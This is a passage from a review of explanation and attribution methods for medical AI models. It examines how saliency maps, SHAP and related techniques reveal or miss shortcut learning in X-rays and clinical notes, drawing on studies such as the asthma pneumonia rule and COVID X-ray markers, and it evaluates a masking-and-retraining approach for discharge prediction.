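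Integrated gradients scored 0.80 for the square, 0.83 for the stripe and 0.72 for the noise on a dataset of flat shapes, and at least 0.98 for all three on a dataset of three-dimensional scenes. On the three-dimensional scenes, the classifier did almost as well when it was given only images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would help a person. Because the test models had their own starting weights, the classifier can't have succeeded just by recognising individual models.

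The two papers are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person would notice the fault from the maps, whereas Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the maps contain any trace of it. The trace is of limited use to the engineer with the knee X-rays, because the classifier learned from labelled maps of 70 models that had the same fault. Somebody had to think of the stripe to build those models, and anyone who has thought of it can add stripes to a few images and watch the predictions, which is much less work than training 200 models.

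Cardozo and colleagues' criticism of the similarity measures is more damaging. They invented an ideal method, whose maps always highlight exactly the right place, and a useless one, whose maps are pure noise. The known-cue measure hardly distinguished the two, giving the ideal method 1.00 and the useless one 0.965, while their Explainer Divergence Scores were 0.82 and 0.51. However, Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity of less than 0.001 between two images of random noise. The high score for useless maps may therefore come from how Cardozo and colleagues generated or scaled the noise, and might not apply to the original X-ray results.

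### Comparing rankings across models

A pattern may appear across many attribution maps and several models even if no single map looks suspicious. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed OSCAR, a method for cues that people can't see. In one example, they trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The training data included 4,975 women with the condition and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 women without it and 25 men with it. The model could therefore do well by recognising the patient's sex.

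OSCAR compares this model with two others, one trained for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. For each model, it divides every X-ray into the same regions, ranks them by average attribution score, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images to produce a single ranking. It then calculates the partial correlation between the suspect model's ranking and the sex model's, which measures how far the two agree after removing what the balanced model's ranking can account for. A high value suggests that the suspect model uses regions that a model would use to determine sex.

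For the chest X-rays, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and the regions chosen. It fell towards zero as the researchers added more women without the condition and men with it to the training data. A common alternative test, which checks whether a simple classifier can predict sex from a model's internal features, did not distinguish the models nearly as well. With one type of network, the classifier's AUROC was 0.92 for the suspect model and 0.91 for the balanced one. A model can evidently contain information about sex without relying on it much for the diagnosis.

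Achara and colleagues also tested whether the regions they had found mattered. In a model that classified hair colour from photographs of faces, with gender as the shortcut, they reduced the influence of the suspicious regions and increased that of the task-related ones. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 21% to 75%. The same change barely helped with the chest X-rays, where signs of sex seem to be spread over much of the image. There, the lowest group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% for one network and fell slightly for the other.

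OSCAR makes real progress on cues that nobody can see, but the auditor still has to suspect a particular attribute, have it recorded for every patient, and train a model to predict it. An unsuspected tag would go unnoticed unless it happened to occur with the chosen attribute. OSCAR also assumes that the same region shows roughly the same part of the body in every image. Notes have no such alignment, since the fortieth word might be a drug in one note and part of a heading in another.

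### Patterns that no single word contains

All the studies with a blur, a stripe or random noise used images, so it is uncertain how much of their findings holds for text. In the closest direct test on text, Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often assume that it does if the second sentence repeats words from the first. In the test pairs, every word of the second sentence also occurred in the first. Highlighting those words can't reveal the pattern, because even a perfect method would have to highlight all of them. Combining attribution with influential training examples worked better. The top-ranked word in the retrieved training pairs occurred in both sentences up to 81% of the time, compared with 17% for a random choice.

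They found a similar pattern in a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. The training questions that most influenced an answer often had the same form as the question being answered, such as "Is X the same as Y?" When the researchers changed "the same as" to "different from", every answer should have changed, but only 23% did. Ordinary highlights might well have given "same" a high score. They could not have revealed the fault, because it was in how the model used the form of the whole question.

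Nobody seems to have run such a test on clinical notes. By inference, the counterparts of a blurred background would be a note's length, style, template and missing sections. Length, at least, is a plausible cue, because *UNMASK* (2026) found that one of the labels in a standard collection of sentence pairs was associated with a second sentence much longer than the first.

Suppose a model predicts long hospital stays and adds 0.001 to the probability for every word in a note, whatever the word is. A 300-word note gains 0.30. The word "drain" adds a further 0.10, so its Shapley value is 0.101, while each of the other 299 words gets 0.001. Length contributes three times as much as the extra effect of "drain", but the auditor sees one word strongly highlighted and the rest barely highlighted. The scores are correct, and the auditor could recover the effect of length by adding up the small ones,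 but few people would think to do that.

Text has an advantage over blurred images because once an auditor thinks of length or a missing heading, a computer can measure it in every note within seconds. Style is much harder to measure, and research on nursing notes shows that clues to a patient's race can remain after explicit mentions are removed. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed these mentions from notes at two hospitals and trained models to predict whether the patient was Black or White. The best AUROC was 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each group from the first hospital's notes lowered its AUROC only to 0.73.

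Many of the words that predict race look harmless. Nurses had mentioned a husband in the notes of 64% of married White women and 50% of married Black women. If "husband" had a high attribution score in a model that predicts discharge, a doctor would probably think of help at home. The model might be using the word for that or as a weak sign of race, and the score would be the same. Such signs can affect care. In one simulation with real notes, researchers made a treatment 30 percentage points less common for Black patients who needed it. A model trained on these decisions, without any explicit mention of race, recommended the treatment to Black patients almost 10 points less often.

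Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten of the notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers conclude that even perfect highlighting would not let experts judge whether a word conveys race. This may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the physicians saw no highlights. The experiment also doesn't fairly compare the physicians with the model, which would have scored about 50% on these notes. The researchers had chosen four that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two for which its prediction was uncertain. AUROC stayed at 0.73 after they removed the top words, which is better evidence that no short list of highlighted words could expose the cue.

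A version of OSCAR for text might rank the words of a vocabulary instead of the regions of an image, and compare the rankings from a discharge model with those from a model that predicts the patient's race or the surgeon who wrote the note. If the two models ranked ordinary words such as "husband" similarly, beyond what a balanced model could explain, the auditor would have evidence that no single note provides. This is untested, and words are harder to work with than image regions because most words don't appear in most notes.

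## What happens when doctors and developers read explanations

Attribution scores are useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from them. In two well-known medical cases, researchers who inspected their models found serious faults but needed doctors' knowledge, outside data or further experiments to understand them.

### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project still chose logistic regression, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why.

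The project had also trained a less accurate system that learns readable if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone might doubt that, but it took doctors to explain it. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that doctors at the next project meeting said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home might have denied asthma patients the care that lowered their risk.

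Nobody found the asthma rule in the neural network itself. The researchers assumed the network had learned it because the rule learner had. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

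Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model with interactions, which has the form

g(P(death)) = β_0 + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, changes the risk. Each f_ij does the same for a pair of features, and g puts the probability on a scale where these contributions add up. With 46 features and ten pairs, a person can inspect every term. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than a random forest's 0.846.

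The asthma pattern appeared again, but chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana later added heart disease. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed these patterns in the 1990s, even after the asthma pattern was found.

With this kind of model, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Caruana advises editing the finished model rather than deleting such variables from the data. One likely reason is that related features, such as wheezing, would take over part of the deleted variable's effect.

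### Letters in the corner of an X-ray

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models in the same way to see what they relied on. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of journal figures and web pages, and their negative images came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly, even if it was unrelated to disease.

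The first evidence of a fault was that the models lost half of their predictive performance on outside data, a set of X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers considered other explanations, but simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

They then produced heat maps, also called saliency maps. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To look for further differences between the sources, the team trained generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of Covid-19, but also added or removed markers and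 altered the borders.

Finally, the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid-19, and one typical of the negative images lowered them. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. This was the best evidence that the models used the markers. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports a similar inspection of saliency maps, which highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The researchers describe these only as possible shortcuts, and a saliency map alone can't support a stronger claim.

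DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works in both places. Networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in both datasets, so a model could exploit any difference in infection rates between men and women. The patient's position in the image was also linked to the label in both datasets. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on how much these shared cues contributed.

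The team already knew that the training data came from badly matched sources, and an earlier study had found that models could exploit text on X-rays. Their result is therefore closer to confirming a strong suspicion than to discovering an unexpected fault.

### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

A doctor reading a prediction about one patient can't retrain the model or alter the images, as DeGrave and colleagues could, but regulators hope that explanations will help doctors too. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration, in its guidance, asks developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review it.

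*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such a review protects patients. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

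Each participant judged two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the predictions and 226 to see the predictions with heat maps. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

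| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. They did not undo the harm from the biased model, because even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians with heat maps were 4.9 points less accurate than they had been without AI.

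For patients over 80, the heat maps highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. To use this clue, clinicians would have had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bones thin with age, infer that the model was using age, and then discount its prediction. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia for whom the model highlighted areas outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the researchers concluded clinicians may not be able to serve as a failsafe against flawed AI.

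### More trust, but not always better decisions

A heat map is a crude explanation, and a more informative one might work better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks for the features dermatologists use, such as thick branched lines. If it finds at least two features of melanoma, it diagnoses melanoma, names the features and outlines them on the image.

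The study had 116 participants, who judged images first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, which was not a significant gain. The explanation also increased their trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Greater trust is valuable if it makes people follow correct advice more often than incorrect advice. With the explanation, agreement with the system rose by 2.4 percentage points overall and by 4.8 points on the images it got wrong, although the second increase could be due to chance.

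*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result with an improved version that showed only the explanation with the highest confidence. 76 dermatologists used it while their eye movements were tracked. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, which was statistically significant. Each dermatologist judged 16 images, so the gain is less than half an extra correct answer per person.

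Everyone saw the same images twice, always with the explanation the second time, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The researchers think seeing the images again had little effect, because other studies suggest that doctors rarely remember individual medical images. But people can also get better at a task without remembering them. Among the 25 participants whose eye movements the team recorded with a dedicated device, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

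*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones read X-rays of arms and hands, using a model that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants judged each image first without AI feedback, then after seeing a heat map, and finally after seeing the model's diagnosis with its percentage confidence. For examinations with a fracture or other abnormality, average accuracy across the two groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heat map and rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

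The heat map showed people where to look but not whether the model treated that area as abnormal, so they may have misread it. Participants always saw the heat map before the diagnosis, and about 43% of them used a mobile phone, so the figures may not reflect hospital practice. Trust fell from about 4 to just over 3 on a five-point scale, which was sensible given how often the model was wrong. But participants still followed some of its bad advice, and by the end the students' accuracy on cases the model got wrong had fallen from 59.0% to 49.4%.

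*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies with a total of 861 clinicians. Of the 33 studies that directly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from incorrect AI advice. Two found a benefit, and both used designs meant to counter overreliance, such as presenting opposing arguments. Two others found harm. In one of these, the researchers selected cases that the AI had got wrong, and clinicians followed its advice in 86% of them.

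The review counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, which is probably too generous. In one of the 23, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions alone, and only to 88.5% with explanations as well. Many of the studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate 31 as having a high risk of bias. In the only test during live clinical work, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses.

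Some experiments can't detect overreliance because the AI in them never gives bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an experiment that included only correct recommendations. In such an experiment, any explanation that persuades people to agree with the AI will improve their accuracy.

### Explanations written in sentences

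A generative model can explain its reasons in words instead of highlighting parts of the input. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others had help from GPT-4, an older language model, which gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

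The group given step-by-step arguments was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the single diagnosis. But this group also received better answers, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. When the researchers kept only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant benefit. They note that this excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference, and that the benefit remained in a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

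In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's incorrect diagnoses 30.4% of the time when it gave a step-by-step argument. When it gave a single diagnosis, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. When it listed five diagnoses, they followed an incorrect first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step arguments helped radiologists spot mistakes, but these figures give that little support. They suggest instead that the list increased errors more than the argument reduced them, though the rates are rough because GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format.

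The study most directly relevant to clinical notes is a survey, *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025). Hou and Wang fine-tuned a BERT-type model to predict death in hospital from intensive care admission notes, and showed 32 clinicians four kinds of explanation: words highlighted by LIME, words highlighted by attention weights, the notes of similar past patients, and short written reasons for and against the prediction. Nearly four-fifths of the participants were nurses.

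Fifteen participants preferred the written reasons and twelve preferred LIME. Nobody ranked attention first, and 21 complained that its highlights had little to do with the outcome. Some objected to highlighted words such as "of" and "with". Fourteen said that LIME's highlights matched their own thinking, and one praised it for picking out "intubated" and "unresponsive". The past patients' notes were the least popular choice for real clinical work, but they increased trust more than either kind of highlighting did. Several participants also asked for confidence levels or references to treatment guidelines. One said that highlights save time on a busy ward, but that written reasons are better when there is time to read them.

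These preferences are a poor guide to faithfulness. GPT-4 wrote the reasons from the note and the predicted outcome, without access to the inner workings of the model that made the prediction. If that model had relied on a template heading, GPT-4 could still have written a convincing paragraph about cardiac arrest. Hou and Wang also checked beforehand that the examples contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant, which could have removed highlights that exposed a shortcut. Two participants wanted LIME to stop highlighting the same words repeatedly, which would make a note easier to read but hide how often staff repeated a cue.

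### Where, but not why

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that a highlight shows which part of the input influenced a model's output, but not why. Readers have to infer the reason themselves, and they tend to choose one that makes the model look sound. The three researchers would rather establish a model's reliability by testing it thoroughly on data from inside and outside the hospital where it was developed.

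In their 2024 paper, Chanda and colleagues illustrate a similar objection, which they attribute to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Suppose a system diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist looks there, finds a suspicious feature and assumes the system used it. But the same area might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and the highlight would look the same if the system had used that instead.

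Highlighted words are more precise than highlighted patches of skin, but they still don't show why the model used them. "Tomorrow" may have a high score because the surgeon expects to discharge the patient then, or because the model has learned that a scan planned for tomorrow usually means a longer stay. If the display shows the sign of the score, readers can rule out one of these explanations. But the sign can't show whether the model uses the surgeon's forecast as evidence of recovery or has just learned how one hospital phrases its notes.

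One response is to build the reasons into the model. The 2024 melanoma system applies a fixed rule to the features it names, so the reader knows how it reached its diagnosis. This improves on a heat map, although the part that detects thick lines could still be reacting to a pen mark. The 2025 version added a separate output for the diagnosis, trained on more images, so its diagnosis no longer had to follow from the features it listed. This later version is the one that improved dermatologists' accuracy, but it gives a weaker guarantee that the explanation is the real reason for the diagnosis.

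Caruana's additive model also needs no separate explanation, because an expert can check every term. But it had 46 named features, whereas notes contain thousands of words whose meaning depends on the words around them. An additive model with a term for each word would be much harder to check, and it would lose information about word order unless it also included terms for a huge number of word combinations.

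DeGrave and colleagues give the best reply to the suggestion that testing alone is enough. A model that relies on a shortcut that works at both hospitals will pass a test at the second one, and their saliency maps and generated images suggested where to look for such shortcuts. They accepted that a highlight proves little by itself, so they also swapped the markers. The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues is therefore strong when a reader has only the highlight, but much weaker when the reader treats it as a lead and can test it.

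### One patient or thousands of predictions

A clinician has to decide whether to follow a single prediction. Suppose a discharge model gives a patient an 80% chance of going home the next day and highlights the word "tomorrow", which looks sensible. If the patient then stays, that isn't evidence of a fault, because a well-calibrated model's 80% forecasts are wrong one time in five.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 of the model's predictions from a second hospital, and "tomorrow" is among the three highest-scoring words in 400 of them. The average forecast in those 400 is 80%, but only 220 of the patients (55%) went home. In the other 4,600, forecasts and outcomes match. The developer has found a group of patients for whom the model's forecasts are much too high, though none of the 400 highlights would have looked odd to the doctor who saw it. The word may not be the cause, since these patients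 could differ in other ways, but the developer can test this by editing the notes and running the model again.

This advantage doesn't make developers good at reading explanations. About half of the 200 participants in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues had trained a model themselves, yet only one group, which had both a warning and TCAV, rejected the faulty dog-breed classifier. Developers also often lack the medical knowledge to judge what they find. Caruana's team needed doctors to explain the asthma rule, and a rule about "dc" or "POD1" would be even harder to interpret for someone who had never worked on a ward. An audit should therefore include clinicians to help interpret patterns across many patients, rather than to check each prediction at the bedside.

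Clinicians know things about their patients that no audit can supply. A nurse may know that the patient's daughter can't collect her until Thursday, and can discount a forecast of earlier discharge without understanding the model. Highlighted text might also help in a way that the heat maps of bone did not, because a surgeon who sees "likely home tomorrow" highlighted may realise that the model's forecast is based on her own and isn't a second opinion. No one seems to have tested this with clinical notes and a deliberately biased model. Until someone does, a specific warning based on an audit, such as "this model overestimates discharge when the note mentions a plan", is probably a safer aid than highlights alone.

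Developers also need to know what the hospital will use the model for. Caruana points out that the asthma pattern is not wrong in itself. It would endanger patients if a hospital used it to decide whom to admit, but it would improve an insurer's forecasts of next year's costs.

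## Masking the words that attribution flags, then retraining

An audit may find that a discharge model copies the surgeons' forecasts, but neither that finding nor a warning attached to the model changes its predictions. In February 2026, Cho and colleagues argued that researchers should use attribution earlier, to decide which words the next model may read. They developed the idea in a second paper in November, which focuses on a model that reads only notes.

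### The case for editing the training notes

Their argument starts from the weaknesses of the usual precautions. A timestamp filter lets "likely home tomorrow" through because the surgeon wrote it before the cutoff. Deleting a standard list of discharge words removes the obvious phrases but may miss indirect ones that a model has learned to use. Explaining the finished model shows which words it uses, but only after training. Researchers have the most control over what a model learns when they choose its training notes, because it can't learn from words missing from those notes.

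Cho and colleagues therefore first train an unrestricted model, which they call an "attribution probe", only to find out which words it relies on. The probe is not used in patient care, so any shortcuts it learns do no harm. The researchers then remove the words that serve as shortcuts and train the model they intend to use.

Masking and retraining take little enough compute to repeat whenever a hospital retrains its model. Cho and colleagues use LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on with about 1% as many parameters. Mistakes in the attribution scores may also matter less here than when a doctor relies on them. If SHAP scores "tomorrow" too high, the next model loses one word, whereas a doctor who trusts a misleading highlight may make a wrong decision about a patient.

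The newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers shows that removing flagged words and retraining can work. Crowd workers with no background in machine learning looked at ten predictions at a time, with the words that LIME ranked highest, and marked the words they thought should be removed. After three rounds, or about eleven minutes of work, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on web pages from elsewhere. The discharge studies lack two advantages of this experiment, which let workers choose any word that LIME showed them and used the web pages as an independent test.

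Cho and colleagues expect masking to lower AUROC somewhat, and they don't regard this as a failure, because part of the original score came from copying the surgeons. That is reasonable, but it makes the method hard to test. If we take a drop in AUROC as evidence that masking removed an invalid cue, and no change as evidence that the model never needed the cue, then no AUROC result can count against masking, and we need other measurements to tell whether it works.

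### From the probe to the masked notes

The probe is BioClinicalBERT, fine-tuned on the spine surgery notes to predict discharge the next day. The researchers compute SHAP values for the tokens in the training notes and average their absolute size across notes. They then mask only words that pass two tests:

masked words = (words with the highest average SHAP values) ∩ (words on a discharge list).

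In the February study, the first test selects the top 1% of tokens for masking. The list, drawn up in advance, includes "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". The researchers replace each selected word with the mask symbol, a placeholder used in the original training of BERT models. They then train the same kind of model again, with the same settings, on the masked notes. In the November study, they leave the validation and test notes unmasked, so that any difference between the two models reflects what the models learned.

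In their example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", Cho and colleagues replace only "tomorrow". A reader can still tell from the rest of the sentence that the patient is expected to leave soon. BERT probably can too, since much of its original training was guessing masked words from their context. They acknowledge that a model may infer the missing word, and say that masking weakens such cues without eliminating them.

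### What happened to the text model

The November study gives these results for the two text models, along with a simpler text model and the best model that used no notes:

| Model | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT, original notes | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.093 |
| BioClinicalBERT, masked notes | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.071 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.112 |
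| LightGBM on structured data only | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.042 |

LightGBM, like XGBoost, combines many decision trees. The structured data include procedure codes, demographic details and laboratory results.

The February study describes a test set of 392 patients, which would include about 88 next-day discharges. On a test set of that size, the original model would find 60 of the 88 and raise 38 false alarms, while the masked model would find 50 and raise 26. The masked model is not obviously an improvement for a bed manager who wants to know tomorrow's numbers, because it makes ten fewer correct predictions in exchange for twelve fewer false alarms.

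The changes are also small for a test of this size. With 88 discharges, an AUROC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.025. The difference between the models is more certain than that because both were tested on the same patients, but Cho and colleagues report no confidence intervals or results from repeated training runs.

Cho and colleagues interpret the higher precision, lower recall and lower Brier score as signs that the model relies less on discharge cues. But the same pattern can appear without any masking. In the February study, they recalibrated a logistic regression that used both notes and structured data, rescaling the trained model's probabilities to match known outcomes. Precision rose from 0.48 to 0.52, recall fell from 0.71 to 0.27, and the Brier score improved from 0.19 to 0.14, while AUROC barely changed (0.78 to 0.79). The recalibrated model used the same words as before,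 so this pattern is poor evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut.

An earlier study of the same task at the same hospital shows how much results can depend on the set-up. In *Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) also trained BioClinicalBERT with LoRA, but made only one pass over a 10% sample of the data. The model's AUROC was 0.55, although its input included every discharge term. LightGBM reached 0.80 on word frequencies after the team masked those terms with fixed rules. BioClinicalBERT reached 0.88 in the later study, and the gap between 0.55 and 0.88 is more than ten times the difference that masking made.

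LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.95 using only structured data. In the February study, a version that also used the notes reached 0.92 on the validation patients. If these figures are comparable, adding the notes did not improve performance, and a hospital worried about copied forecasts could leave the notes out.

However, they may not be comparable. Procedure codes were among the main predictors in the structured data, and hospitals sometimes register these codes only at the end of a stay. The Brier score of 0.042 also looks too low. If the model predicted discharge whenever its probability was at least 0.5, each wrong prediction has a squared error of at least 0.25. With 22% of patients leaving the next day, the reported precision and recall mean that about 15% of predictions were wrong. Those errors alone would add at least about 0.037 to the Brier score, leaving almost no error for the other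 85% of predictions. The researchers may have used a different threshold or a different mix of patients.

### What the word list decides

Attribution only narrows an existing list of words to mask, by dropping those that the probe hardly uses, so this method can't discover an unsuspected cue. It would leave a template heading that wasn't on the list in the notes, even if that heading had the highest SHAP value of all. It would also leave any clue in the number or dates of the notes, which matters if the note windows depended on the discharge date. Neither paper makes clear whether they did.

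Researchers could skip SHAP and mask the whole list. Neither discharge study tests this alternative, so there is no evidence that attribution improves on it. Narrowing the list with SHAP could also do harm. When several phrases carry the same information, each can get a low score, and any phrase the probe made little use of stays in the text, where the next model can learn it. If "tomorrow" is masked, that model might rely on "POD1" or "in the morning".

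*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a practical problem in clinical text. The researchers also masked high-scoring tokens and retrained, but they did it to test attribution methods. Cho and colleagues mask only once, whereas these researchers masked 10% of the tokens, trained a new model, computed new scores, and repeated this until no tokens were left. For detecting diabetes in discharge summaries, masking by gradients reduced performance more than masking random tokens only if they recomputed the scores after each round. When they used the first model's scores throughout, the retrained models could rely on other words instead of the masked ones.

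Masking every use of a word also removes harmless uses, such as "home" in "home oxygen" and "lives at home with daughter", or "tomorrow" in "MRI tomorrow". The February study first applies fixed rules that mask "tomorrow" only near words such as "discharge" or "go home", to keep its neutral uses. But the SHAP step that follows replaces a selected word wherever it occurs, so it removes those neutral uses too if "tomorrow" is selected.

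A small change to the procedure would let the researchers find new cues. They could show clinicians the high-scoring words that are not on the list and ask how each one gets into a note. Most would be ordinary medical terms, but the clinicians might recognise a surgeon's initials or a heading from the form for routine operations.

### The mask symbol as a new shortcut

A model can still learn from a masked word because the mask reveals that a flagged word was there. Suppose 220 of 1,000 training patients go home the next day. A discharge phrase appears in the notes of 132 of them, and in the notes of 78 of the 780 who stay. Of the patients whose notes contain the phrase, 63% (132 of 210) go home the next day, compared with 11% (88 of 790) of those whose notes lack it. If every discharge phrase is replaced with the same symbol, the symbol predicts discharge exactly as well as the phrase did.

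Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this problem for images. In their example, a classifier has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. If researchers blank out the object and retrain, the new classifier can get the answer from the position of the blank area. Rong and colleagues split the information that remains after masking into three parts:

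I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

Here C is the label, M is the pattern of masked positions, and x′ is the masked input. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much A reveals about B. The first term on the right is what the remaining content reveals about the label once the mask pattern is known. The second is what the pattern reveals by itself. The third is a correction, which is zero if the pattern can be reconstructed from the masked input. A reserved symbol makes the masked positions easy to identify, so the new model can still use everything the pattern reveals about the label. Rong and colleagues instead fill the gaps with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise, so that the mask is hard to detect.

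The November study masks only the training notes, so the symbol never appears in the test notes. In the example above, a model that had learned to rely on the symbol would give every test patient an 11% chance, and its recall at a threshold of 0.5 would fall to zero. The effect would be smaller for BioClinicalBERT, which also uses the rest of the note, but it could explain some of the fall in recall from 0.68 to 0.57. The model would then be predicting fewer positives because a shortcut was missing at test time, and it would still not have learned to predict without one.

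This can't be the whole explanation, because the Brier score worsens in the example, from 0.127 to 0.183, but improved in the study. Lower forecasts improve the Brier score only if the earlier forecasts were too high. They may have been too high here because, according to the February study, the probe's training gave extra weight to the rarer class, which tends to raise the predicted chance of discharge.

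Word-frequency models have a similar problem because the software that counts words usually drops brackets and punctuation. The mask symbol would become the ordinary word "mask", with its own column in the data and its own word pairs, such as "home mask".

Masking can also leak the label when researchers choose the words to mask separately for each text. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a film review classifier that treats "bad" as a sign of a negative review. If researchers mask "bad" only in the negative reviews, any review that still contains the word must be positive. Cho and colleagues avoid this leak by masking each selected word in all the training notes.

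### Three classifiers that stopped predicting discharge

The largest effect appeared in the February study's combined models, which used 627 columns of structured data and 10,000 columns of word and word-pair frequencies. Before the SHAP step, LightGBM correctly predicted 51 next-day discharges among the 313 validation patients, missed 19 and wrongly predicted 17. After it, LightGBM, XGBoost and a random forest predicted that nobody would go home the next day, although their AUROC was still about 0.9. Cho and colleagues call this a "strict governance effect" and suggest that a hospital would need to lower the threshold for predicting discharge.

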